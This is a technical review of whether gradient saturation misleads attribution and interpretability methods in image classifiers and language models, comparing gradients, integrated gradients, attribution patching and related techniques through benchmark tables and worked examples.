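Few studies seem to have measured saturation directly in newer image classifiers, though researchers often mention it. For example, *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) lists saturation as a possible limitation of gradient methods, but names the instability of raw gradients as their main weakness. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) also describes the gradients of vision transformers as noisy, and attributes the noise to components such as attention and layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values.

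Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark allows an indirect check. They applied 13 attribution methods to eight classifiers, using the same 1,000 photographs and differentiating the logit. One test measures how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. The boxes are large, so a random pixel would fall inside one about 61% of the time. SmoothGrad, one of the methods, averages the gradients computed on several noisy copies of the image.

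| Classifier | Design | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Gradient × input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer, attention across the whole image | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Swin-B | Transformer, attention within local windows | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| PVT-v2 | Transformer, attention to a coarser copy of the image | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
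| MaxViT-S | Transformer, local and global attention | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolutional and transformer layers | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Transformer, attention without a softmax | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Transformer, attention without a softmax | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

On ViT-B/16, Swin-B and PVT-v2, IG does no better than gradient × input, but both are close to chance, so their agreement is almost no evidence about saturation. Saturation could produce the clearest gap, which is on EfficientViT-B2, where IG scores 0.90 and gradient × input scores 0.64.

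But SmoothGrad's results suggest that noisy gradients are the more likely cause. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of the image without moving towards a baseline, yet it raises the plain gradient's score on EfficientViT-B2 from 0.66 to 0.92. If the output were flat all around the image, the noisy copies would have tiny gradients too, and averaging them would recover little, unless the noise was strong enough to move them out of the flat region. SmoothGrad also clearly beats the plain gradient on the four transformers where IG stays close to chance.

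Gradients at the input still contain useful information in all eight classifiers. Nishankar and colleagues also measured how much of each map's total score fell inside the object's exact outline. The outline covered 18% of the average image but contained 29% to 46% of the total score for gradient × input.

Grad-CAM also did well on the box test for most of these classifiers, scoring 0.93 on ViT-B/16 and 1.00 on Swin-B. It scored only 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, but Nishankar and colleagues trace this to features spread too evenly across the image, not to vanishing gradients.

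All of these scores measure location, and a classifier can legitimately use the background. Nishankar and colleagues also rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before scoring it, which hides how large the gradients were. Recording the gradient's size before rescaling, the sum of gradient × input, and the change in the logit from the baseline would measure saturation in the same classifiers much more directly.

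## Do the words that decide a language model's prediction get tiny gradients?

The words that decide a prediction often get tiny gradients when the output is a probability or a log-probability. If a language model is nearly certain of the next word, the softmax shrinks the gradient for every word in the prompt. In a large sample of one model's mathematical reasoning, this happened for more than half of the predictions. But the softmax shrinks all the gradients by the same factor, so the most important word can still have the largest gradient. Evidence on whether gradients rank words correctly is mixed. They rank words about as well as integrated gradients (IG) or better on several large models, but worse in one practical application.

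### From a word to a vector to a score

A language model splits text into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding vector. A word like "more" can't be changed by a small amount, but the numbers in its embedding can, so backpropagation gives a partial derivative for each number. An embedding may have thousands of entries, so the analyst has to reduce their derivatives to one score per token.

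One way is to multiply each derivative by the matching entry of the embedding and add up the products, which gives a score that can be positive or negative. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, add up the entries of IG like this, which preserves completeness. Another way is to take the vector's length, or norm. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use lengths, which are never negative. The two approaches can disagree, as in this example with two-entry embeddings:

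| | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient | (2, −2) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Length of the gradient | 2.83 | 0.71 |
| Gradient × input, added up | 0 | 1.5 |

Word A has the longest gradient, but its score is zero because its two products cancel when summed, not because of saturation. An analyst who sees a score of zero for an important word should therefore check the length of its gradient before attributing the zero to a flat output.

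### What stands for a missing word?

Halving a photograph's brightness still gives a photograph, but halving a word's embedding usually gives a vector that doesn't correspond to any word. Common baselines for text are a vector of zeros and the embedding of a special token that marks a masked word or pads out a short text. Sarpong and Commey also mention a paraphrase of the sentence. The choice of baseline changes what the scores mean. For example, a paraphrase keeps most of the sentence's meaning, so the scores would mainly explain the effect of the wording.

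The path from the baseline also causes problems. Liu and colleagues scaled a prompt's embeddings up from zero in LLaMA-3.2 1B, a small language model. At about 1% of full size, the gradients were large and fell mostly on the first few tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, early tokens that draw heavy attention regardless of their meaning. Layers that rescale vectors to a standard size probably contribute, because the same small change alters a vector's direction about 100 times as much when it is 1% as long.

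These gradients distorted the IG map. When the model predicted that a person was a "liberal", the plain gradient highlighted the word "Columbia", but IG gave so much credit to the early tokens that "Columbia" no longer stood out.

### An early language model with misleading gradients

In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues found early evidence of saturation in an LSTM language model. For each of 20 random passages, they had the model predict the next word from ten words while they scaled those words' embeddings up from zero. In 19 passages, the probability of the next word started near zero, moved around, and then levelled off as the embeddings neared full scale. In the other passage, where the word to predict was the placeholder for words outside the model's vocabulary, the probability started above zero.

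They also compared gradients with IG for the word "than" in a sentence beginning "the shareholders claimed more than". The model gave "than" a probability of 0.53.

| | the | shareholders | claimed | more | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | −0.181 | −0.136 | 0.189 | 0.661 | 0.532 |
| Gradient | 0.0007 | −0.0021 | 0.0054 | −0.0009 | 0.0031 |

IG gives most of the credit to "more", which often comes before "than" in English. The gradient ranks "claimed" first and gives "more" a slightly negative score.

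The flattening that causes these tiny gradients must happen before the softmax, perhaps in the LSTM's sigmoid and tanh gates. At a probability of 0.53, the softmax is still near its steepest, with a slope of 0.249 out of a maximum of 0.25.

In a second example, the model gave the name "ual" a probability of 0.0062, although the name had appeared earlier in the sentence. IG ranked that earlier mention first by a wide margin, but the gradient ranked it below "after" and "news". The gradient scores add up to about 3% of the probability. A probability this low is flat, but its logarithm isn't. Dividing the scores by 0.0062 gives scores for the log-probability, which still add up to only about 0.03.

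Both examples are the harmful kind, where the gradient is small and ranks the words wrongly. But they are only two sentences, and the case that "more" decides the prediction rests on knowledge of English rather than on a test that removes the word. Also, current language models are transformers, which work very differently from LSTMs.

### How often is the log-probability nearly flat?

We can estimate how often the softmax flattens a current model's output from how confident the model is at each token. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, solve problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. They recorded the entropy of the model's prediction at each of more than a million tokens. Entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ over all possible next tokens, is zero when the model is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

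The entropy was below 0.01 for 50.64% of the tokens. With natural logarithms, an entropy that low means the top token's probability is above about 0.9987. As shown earlier, the slope of the top token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, so for these tokens it is below about 0.0013. When p is 0.5, the slope is 0.5, which is nearly 400 times as large.

The entropy was above 0.672 for only 20% of the tokens. If only two tokens were possible, an entropy of 0.672 would mean probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.4, and a slope of 0.4 for the more likely token. Even if the remaining probability were spread evenly over 150,000 tokens, the slope would be at least 0.04.

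Rounding could make some of these small slopes exactly zero. If a program computed the softmax in bf16, probabilities above 0.9987 would round to 1, and the top logit's slope would be zero for more than half of the predictions in this sample.

The figures may not apply to ordinary prose, which is often less predictable than algebra. Many of the low-entropy tokens were also tokens few people would want to explain, such as word endings and fragments of code. High-entropy tokens were often words that direct the argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "wait". Confidence also indicates only whether the softmax is saturated. A logit may have a large gradient when its probability has a tiny one, or the reverse, as in the LSTM.

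### Small for every word, or wrong about which word?

The softmax shrinks every word's gradient by the same factor, and most software rescales the scores before colouring the words, so the shrinking doesn't usually mislead someone reading a saliency map of one prediction.

The ranking goes wrong when flatness affects some words more than others. Suppose a prompt gives a person's name twice, and either mention is enough for the model to repeat it. The gradients for both mentions may be close to zero, while a comma that slightly changes the model's confidence gets the highest score. Rescaling would make this map worse by giving the comma's small gradient the brightest colour.

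Uniform shrinking does cause problems when an analyst explains several predictions at once. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If the model writes "Paris, a large city" with a probability of 0.9987 for "Paris" and 0.6 for "large", the softmax factor is about 300 times as big for "large" as for "Paris", so the gradient of the sum mostly reflects the choice of "large". The analyst can avoid this by explaining each token separately or by using logit margins.

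### Gradients and IG on large language models

Liu and colleagues tested how well different methods rank tokens by their importance to the prediction in six language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In one test, LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a story passage, which depends on clues from several sentences. In the other, it predicts the last word of an English translation of a German text. For each of 1,000 passages per test, they replaced the highest-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how much the log-probability of the correct word fell, with a larger fall indicating a better ranking.

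All three methods below explain the correct word's logit. IG uses 20 steps from a baseline of zeros.

| Model | LAMBADA: gradient | LAMBADA: gradient × input | LAMBADA: IG | Translation: gradient | Translation: gradient × input | Translation: IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.30 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 1.16 | 1.12 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.68 | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
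| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.34 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 1.64 | 1.56 | 0.69 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.78 | 1.70 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 1.17 | 1.34 |

Gradient × input clearly beat IG in six of the twelve comparisons, came within 0.01 of it in five, and lost in one. Random rankings scored between 0.18 and 0.42, so the gradient at the actual input carries a lot of information about which words matter. If saturation often gave the decisive words tiny gradients in these models, IG should have had an advantage.

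IG may have been at a disadvantage, though. Twenty steps is at the low end of the range Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, and they used more for translation. Liu and colleagues also score each token by the length of its IG vector, so positive and negative entries that would cancel in a sum both increase the score.

The results also depend on how the test removes a word. When Liu and colleagues used padding tokens instead of zeros, gradient × input kept its lead on the LLaMA models, but the differences on the Gemma models almost disappeared. For Gemma-3 1B on LAMBADA, the scores changed from 1.56 and 0.69 to 0.80 and 0.81. IG's one clear win, on translation with Gemma-3 4B, also disappeared.

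Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite order when trying to steer a model towards better answers by adding a vector to its internal activations. To build the vector, they found the three words that most favoured a good answer over a bad one and the three that most favoured the bad answer. They masked each group in turn and recorded how the activations changed. They measured the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on three multiple-choice tests, which covered truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given text.

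| How the words were chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 50.1% |
| At random | 52.8% |
| Plain gradient | 55.4% |
| SmoothGrad | 58.2% |
| IG | 59.8% |

Nguyen and colleagues chose IG because gradients can shrink when a model is confident. But SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, closed almost two-thirds of the gap between the plain gradient and IG. Those copies stay close to the actual input, so noise in the gradients may explain more of the gap than saturation does.

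They explain the log-probability of the good answer minus that of the bad one, which also makes one kind of saturation less likely. If each answer is a single token, this equals the difference between the two logits, which the softmax doesn't flatten. For longer answers, the softmax terms don't fully cancel, but the log-probability of an unlikely answer usually still has a nonzero gradient. Accuracy after steering only indirectly measures whether a method found the right words, because it also depends on how well the vector works on new questions.

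### Can second derivatives find what the gradient misses?

Some newer methods use second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes. Liu and colleagues use them to explain the model's whole prediction. They measure how far the prediction moves when a word's embedding changes, using a standard measure called the KL divergence. The divergence is zero at the actual input and can't be negative, so the input is a minimum and the divergence's gradient there is exactly zero for every word. The second derivatives aren't zero there, so they can be used to find the words that would move the prediction most.

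Their method, Fisher Scope, finds the direction in the model's final internal state that changes the prediction most, and measures how strongly each word can push the state in that direction. This takes only one backward pass. As the model becomes certain, the prediction gets less sensitive even in this direction. That would scale every word's score by the same factor, so the method leaves the factor out because it doesn't affect the ranking. Fisher Scope or a related method significantly beat the better of gradient × input and IG in 10 of the 12 comparisons, mostly by small margins.

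Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use second derivatives to deal with flat regions. HETA scores a word by adding a measure of curvature to the change in the prediction when the word is masked. It then multiplies the result by a gate, which estimates how much information attention carries from that word to the prediction. The paper motivates the method with this function:

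f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2)

At (0, 0) the ReLU receives −2, so the output and both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients also gives zero if the baseline is (−1, −1), because the ReLU stays off along the whole path. Pramanik and colleagues call this a failure, since raising x₁ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1.

Zero seems right here, because the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so there is no change to credit to either feature. The example shows only that x₁ could affect the output at a different input, (2.1, 0), where IG with a baseline of (0, 0) gives x₁ exactly 0.1. It is reasonable to ask what a word could do if it were different, but that is a separate question from what produced the prediction.

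Curvature wouldn't help with this example anyway, because a ReLU that is off has a second derivative of zero as well as a slope of zero. Pramanik and colleagues also mention softplus, log(1 + e^z), a smooth version of the ReLU. At z = −10, its slope and second derivative are both about 0.000045.

The network with two redundant features, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), is a better test. At (1, 1), both features helped raise the output from 0 to 1, but the gradients and second derivatives are zero, and masking either feature alone doesn't change the output. HETA's components would therefore give both features zero, while IG gives each 0.5.

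HETA did well when Pramanik and colleagues tested it on real models. They replaced the internal information from selected words with values from another run and measured how much the log-probability of the correct word fell. The table shows how well each method's ranking of the words correlated with these drops over 2,000 examples. Attention rollout follows attention through the layers without using gradients.

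| Method | GPT-J 6B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| HETA without the gate | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Attention rollout | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Plain gradient | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The plain gradient is clearly the weakest of these, although its ranking is far from random. Most of HETA's improvement over it comes from tracing attention, since removing the gate eliminates about two-thirds of HETA's lead even though the remaining score still includes the curvature.

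Another test in the paper checked whether a method's top five words included any of the relevant evidence. HETA succeeded in 86% of cases and IG in 52%. HETA's rate fell to 77% without curvature, 73% without masking and 70% without the gate, so curvature helps but matters least of the three. The paper also reports that HETA beats IG on a measure of how much credit falls on relevant text, but this result is harder to interpret. By the paper's definition, the measure can't exceed 1 when no word gets negative credit, yet HETA's reported values are between 4.25 and 5.10.

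## Why do gradients miss important parts inside language models?

Researchers also use gradients to find which internal parts of a language model produce an output. Saturation can hide the parts that control attention, because an attention weight near 0 or 1 barely responds to small changes. Gradients can also mislead for reasons other than saturation. They can miss a part whose effects nearly cancel, and the way a model rescales its internal state can make the scores add up to zero. Some of these faults can be fixed with little extra computation, but on a standard benchmark the simplest gradient estimate sometimes does as well as the methods meant to improve on it.

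### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Activation patching tests whether an internal part of a model matters for an answer by swapping in that part's value from another prompt. The clean prompt, whose answer the analyst wants to explain, might be "City: Barcelona, Country:", and the corrupted prompt might be "City: Beijing, Country:". The analyst runs the model on both, then runs the clean prompt again with one internal value, such as a neuron's activation at one word, set to its value from the corrupted prompt. If "Spain" becomes much less likely, that neuron matters for the answer.

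Each test needs its own run of the model, and there can be billions of parts to test. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron values for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2022, estimates all these effects at once. Let a be a part's value on the clean prompt, a′ its value on the corrupted prompt, and L the measure of the model's behaviour, such as a logit. The estimate is

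L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

with the derivative taken on the clean run. Apart from the sign, this is gradient × input with the corrupted value as the baseline. Two forward passes and one backward pass give an estimate for every part.

The analyst can then run real patching on the parts with the largest estimates. This exposes any part whose estimate was too high, but it misses important parts with tiny estimates. Kramár and colleagues therefore focus on these missed parts. They check the estimates against the results of real patching, which can itself understate a part's role when later layers compensate for the change.

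### An attention weight near 1

An attention head moves information between words. Each word has a key and a value, and the word that receives the information has a query. The head multiplies the query by each key to get a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then outputs the weighted average of the values.

For example, an attention head might read two words, with single numbers for the query and keys. The query is 4. The first word's key is 2 and the second word's key is 0, so their scores are 8 and 0, and the first word gets a weight of 0.9997. On the corrupted prompt, the first word's key is −2. Swapping in that key changes the first word's score to −8 and its weight to 0.0003. The first word's value adds 3 to a logit when it gets all the attention, and the second word's value adds nothing.

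| How the effect is calculated | Change in the weight | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Real swap | −0.999 | −3.00 |
| Gradient on the clean run | −0.005 | −0.016 |
| Integrated gradients (IG), 5 steps | −0.947 | −2.84 |
| Softmax recomputed, gradient for the rest | −0.999 | −3.00 |

When only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid of its score. The sigmoid's slope at a score of 8 is 0.00034, and multiplying that by the score's change of −16 gives an estimated change in the weight of −0.005. The actual change is almost −1, so the estimate is almost 200 times too small. The query has the same problem because it also affects the output only through the softmax.

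The gradient still estimates the effect of the first word's value well, because the logit responds to that value in proportion to the attention weight, which is almost 1. So when attention saturates, gradients miss the parts that decide where a head attends, but not the content it copies from there.

### The missed queries and keys in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues looked for this fault in the language model Pythia-12B, using the prompts about Barcelona and Beijing. They ranked the parts of its attention heads by the real effect of a swap and by the gradient estimate of that effect. Many parts, especially queries and keys, had large real effects but low estimates. For many of these queries and keys, a swap changed an attention weight substantially, as expected if saturation caused the low estimates.

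Their fix recomputes the attention softmax. For each query or key, it calculates the exact change in the attention weights and multiplies that by the gradient with respect to those weights. It still uses a gradient for everything after the softmax. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

Recomputing the softmax removed many of the misses and accounted for most of the improvement on attention parts for this pair of prompts. This repair changes only how the estimate handles the softmax, so the softmax must have caused those misses. Some of them may not have involved an attention weight near 0 or 1 on the clean run, because the repair corrects for every kind of curvature in the softmax.

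A neuron's activation function can be flat too, but the precaution is simpler. Kramár and colleagues take the neuron's value after that function instead of before it. The real swap has the same effect at either point, but the gradient no longer passes through the function.

The final softmax matters less in this experiment. It flattens the log-probability that Kramár and colleagues measured, but this doesn't change the ranking of the parts for a single pair of prompts.

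### Effects that cancel

Gradients can also miss a part's effect when no flat function is involved. A part can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect of a swap is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99 for the indirect effect, and the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

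The repair, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the model has 11 layers and the part's whole indirect effect goes through one of them. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00. Blocking the layer that contains the part itself leaves 0, and blocking any one of the other nine leaves 0.01. The new estimate is 1.09/10, or about 0.11. The part no longer looks negligible, though the estimate comes this close to the true total partly because of the numbers chosen here.

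On the same prompts, GradDrop greatly improved the estimates for the three neurons that ordinary attribution patching had missed most badly. For two of them, the direct effects were 5.35 and 12.2 times the size of the total effects, which is strong evidence of cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer. It helps less when the analyst averages over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues call the combination of GradDrop and the softmax repair AtP*, and they recommend it for single pairs of prompts. For averages over many prompts, they recommend the softmax repair alone for attention parts and plain attribution patching for neurons.

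### How large could a missed effect be?

Even AtP* can miss an important part, so Kramár and colleagues devised a test of how large a missed effect could be. They set aside the 1,024 parts with the highest AtP* estimates and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining part, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates that part's effect without using a gradient. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the largest effect among the remaining parts.

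Testing more subsets tightens the limit. In one case where AtP* had missed a fairly large effect, the limit fell to the size of that effect reasonably early. The test depends on effects adding up, so interactions, such as those between redundant parts, bias its results.

Gradients missed only a small minority of the important parts. Plain attribution patching found the important parts with far fewer runs than methods that patch blocks or random subsets, and AtP* improved on it. The experiments used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and only a few sets of prompts. Kramár and colleagues evaluated how the estimates ranked the parts, but not how accurate the size of each estimate was. They also found that AtP* did noticeably worse on one task when the real test restored clean values in a corrupted run, and they have no satisfactory explanation.

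### From parts to connections

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, applies the same estimate to the connections between a model's parts, called edges. The parts of a transformer add their outputs to a shared running total, called the residual stream, so the input to a later part is a sum of earlier outputs. Each edge is one term in that sum. EAP multiplies the change in the sending part's output by the gradient with respect to the receiving part's input. Testing edges one by one would be slow even in older models, because GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges and GPT-2 XL has more than 2.2 million.

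The edges with the highest scores form a circuit, a small subnetwork that should reproduce the behaviour on its own. To test a circuit, researchers give every edge outside it the value from the corrupted prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is how much of the difference between the clean and corrupted results remains, with 100% for a perfect circuit.

The choice of metric, like saturation, can give an edge a gradient near zero. For example, the KL divergence between the patched prediction and the clean one is at its minimum on the clean run, as in Fisher Scope, so its gradient there is exactly zero for every edge. With two possible tokens, a swap that lowers the logit margin from 2 to 0 raises the divergence from 0 to 0.33, but EAP estimates a change of 0. This error comes from the metric rather than from saturation in the network, and the analyst can avoid it by using the difference between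 two logits instead.

Another solution is to average gradients at points away from the clean run. EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced in 2024, does this by adding IG to EAP. It moves the input in steps between the two prompts, averages the gradients from those steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in the sending part's output. This approximates the conductance of Dhamdhere and colleagues, which multiplies each gradient by the change in the part's output at that step. The approximation is close when the output changes at a steady rate.

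### Near-zero gradients at both ends of the path

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *EAP-GP* that EAP-IG also suffers from saturation. They examined one edge in GPT-2 on sentences that name two people, such as Amy and Laura, and then describe Laura giving something away, so the next word should be "Amy". With five steps between the clean and corrupted values, the gradient stayed close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path, so almost all the attribution came from the middle.

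The attention example behaves the same way. As the score falls from 8 to −8, the slope of the attention weight stays below 0.01 over the first and last fifths of the path and reaches 0.25 in the middle. IG with five steps still recovers 95% of the real effect. The flat ends don't distort the integral, because the output barely changes there, but they do waste steps, which matters when there are only five. The flat stretches that Miglani and colleagues studied in image classifiers were more damaging because the gradients on them stayed large.

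EAP-GP replaces the straight path with one that depends on the model. At each step, it moves the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its corrupted output. Every step has the same length, however small the gradient, so the path can leave a flat region quickly. But the published rule doesn't guarantee that the path ends at the corrupted value. The method multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, as if the path were straight, so its scores may not add up to the change in the output.

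Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods on six tasks. In the Country-Capital task, the model completes phrases such as "Port Vila, the capital of". Sparsity is the percentage of edges left out of the circuit.

| Model and task | Sparsity | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, Country-Capital | 99.2% | 43.96% | 74.92% | 83.46% |
| GPT-2 XL, Country-Capital | 96.8% | 87.06% | 92.03% | 94.17% |
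| GPT-2 Small, choosing a name | 97.5% | 56.94% | 62.47% | 80.08% |
| GPT-2 XL, choosing a name | 98.39% | 73.07% | 74.77% | 74.51% |
| GPT-2 XL, choosing "he" or "she" | 98.8% | 98.26% | 98.96% | 99.58% |

At 99.2% sparsity, the Country-Capital circuit keeps about 18,000 edges, and EAP-IG and EAP-GP choose much better edges than EAP does. With four times as many edges, the gaps shrink to a few percentage points. On the other two GPT-2 XL tasks, the three methods perform about equally well.

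EAP also does poorly in small circuits partly because the procedure deletes any head that has no incoming edge in the circuit, and EAP selects many such heads. In GPT-2 Small, this sometimes left an empty circuit with a faithfulness of about zero. Zero gradients may be why EAP leaves out the incoming edges, but the deletion rule makes the resulting loss of faithfulness worse.

The evidence that EAP-GP outperforms EAP-IG is also weaker than its largest gains suggest. On a year-completion task with GPT-2 Small at 97.5% sparsity, EAP-GP scores 99.8% and EAP-IG 97.6% in one of the paper's tables, but EAP-IG is ahead in another, with 99.45% against 98.98%. EAP-GP also took longer. On the name task, it took 233 seconds and EAP-IG took 50, with both using five steps, so EAP-IG could have used more than 20 steps in the same time. A comparison with equal computing time would show how much of the gain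 comes from the new path.

### Why normalisation makes the scores sum to zero

Transformers also rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer reads it and before the model computes its logits. In a simplified version, the model divides a vector n by its length, so doubling n doesn't change the result. Suppose n = (3, 4), which has length 5, and the output is the first entry of the rescaled vector, 3/5 = 0.6. The output's derivatives are 0.128 for the first entry of n and −0.096 for the second. Gradient × input gives 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero.

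This happens with any function f that ignores the scale of its input. If f(cn) = f(n) for every positive c, then differentiating both sides with respect to c at c = 1 gives

Σᵢ nᵢ · ∂f/∂nᵢ = 0.

The sum is gradient × input with a baseline of zero. If an analyst applies gradient × input to the final residual stream, the scores for any logit add up to zero apart from a tiny numerical correction, even if the logit is very sensitive to that stream. An analyst who compares this sum with the change in the logit could wrongly conclude that the network is saturated. The size of the gradient distinguishes this case from saturation, because here it is far from zero. At earlier layers the sum need not be zero, because later layers add outputs that don't grow in proportion to the stream. With a baseline from a corrupted prompt, the sum is also not forced to be zero.

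One solution is to treat the length as a constant in the backward pass. The first entry then gets 3 × 1/5 = 0.6 and the second gets 0, which adds up to the output. But this ignores the second entry's effect on the length. Without that entry, the vector would have length 3 and the output would be 1.

Kramár and colleagues worked out when freezing the length estimates a swap's effect better than the ordinary gradient does. If the swap replaces (1, 0) with (0, 1), the rescaled result is (0, 1). Freezing gives this exactly, while the ordinary gradient gives (1, 1). If the swap replaces (1, 0) with (2, 0), the rescaled result stays at (1, 0). The ordinary gradient gives this exactly, while freezing gives (2, 0). They conclude that freezing should help when the swap replaces most of the residual stream with a vector of similar length in a very different direction, and usually hurts when the change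 is small. They didn't test this in a real model.

### RelP and what it ignores

Jafari and colleagues introduced relevance patching (RelP) in 2025. It extends freezing to most of the model's nonlinear operations and changes only the backward pass.

| Operation | What RelP holds constant | What gets no credit |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | the size of the vector | changes to that size |
| SiLU, z · σ(z) | the factor σ(z) | changes to that factor |
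| Attention | the attention weights | queries and keys |

Many language models also multiply two activations together, and gradient × input counts such a product twice, as it does in an LSTM's gates. If the activations are 3 and 4, it assigns the full product of 12 to each. RelP halves the gradient at each product, so each activation gets 6. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that with this rule, RelP satisfies completeness for a baseline of zero with a single backward pass.

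Unlike DeepLIFT, RelP passes almost no credit through a flat unit. Suppose a feature pushes the input of a SiLU from 2 on the corrupted prompt down to −5 on the clean one, lowering its output by 1.80. RelP multiplies the input change of −7 by the frozen factor σ(−5), or 0.0067, to get −0.05. This score has the right sign, unlike the positive score from the ordinary derivative, but it still misses almost all the credit. For a SiLU, freezing σ(z) is the same as the rule in layer-wise relevance propagation that replaces the slope with f(z)/z.

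Even so, RelP worked well when Arora and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose the verb that agrees with a subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". For each of four sentence types, they scored the model's neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and removing those neurons eliminated nearly all of it. IG needed more neurons to do as well, although it used ten backward passes. RelP also beat IG for most other ways of dividing the model into components.

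The final tests used the original model, so RelP's changes to the backward pass can't have inflated its results. RelP recovers little of the credit lost in a unit that is off, so its advantage over IG probably doesn't come from fixing saturation. It more likely comes from frozen operations giving less noisy gradients. Arora and colleagues describe IG as noisy in deep models, but this experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

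### Giving queries and keys their credit back

Because RelP freezes the attention weights, it misses effects that pass through them. In the example with two words, swapping the key changed the logit by −3. The ordinary gradient estimated a change of −0.016, and RelP's estimate is exactly 0. RelP also gives an estimate of 0 for a neuron whose only role is to change a later head's attention. It therefore cannot replace the softmax repair in AtP*.

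Several variants still pass gradients through the queries and keys. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) try a version of RelP that uses ordinary gradients through attention and so loses completeness. AttnLRP (2024) also leaves the softmax's derivative unchanged, but halves the gradient where two quantities are multiplied.

Edin and colleagues argue that saturated attention is a major reason why gradient methods fail in language models. Their method, GIM, divides the attention scores by 2 before the softmax in the backward pass, which makes the softmax less steep in the middle but also less flat at the ends. In the two-word example, this step alone would change the estimate from −0.016 to −0.42, which is much better but still only about a seventh of the real effect.

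ACC++ is a method for finding what makes a head attend to a particular word. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) apply IG to the attention weight itself to rank the signals that earlier parts of the model send to the head. They remove the signals in that order, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. An earlier version approximated the attention weight with a linear function, which they say added irrelevant parts. On the name task in Gemma-2 2B, the new circuits had 87 parts on average, compared with 688 before. ACC++ also defines the signals more narrowly, so its better treatment of the softmax may explain only some of the reduction.

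### Results on a shared benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) lets researchers compare these methods on the same tasks. It builds circuits of many sizes from each method's scores. One of its measures is the average distance between the circuits' faithfulness and 1, so lower is better. Arora and colleagues report these results for Llama 3.1. The methods in the last two rows score whole parts instead of edges.

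| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Easier science questions | Harder science questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching, whole parts | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
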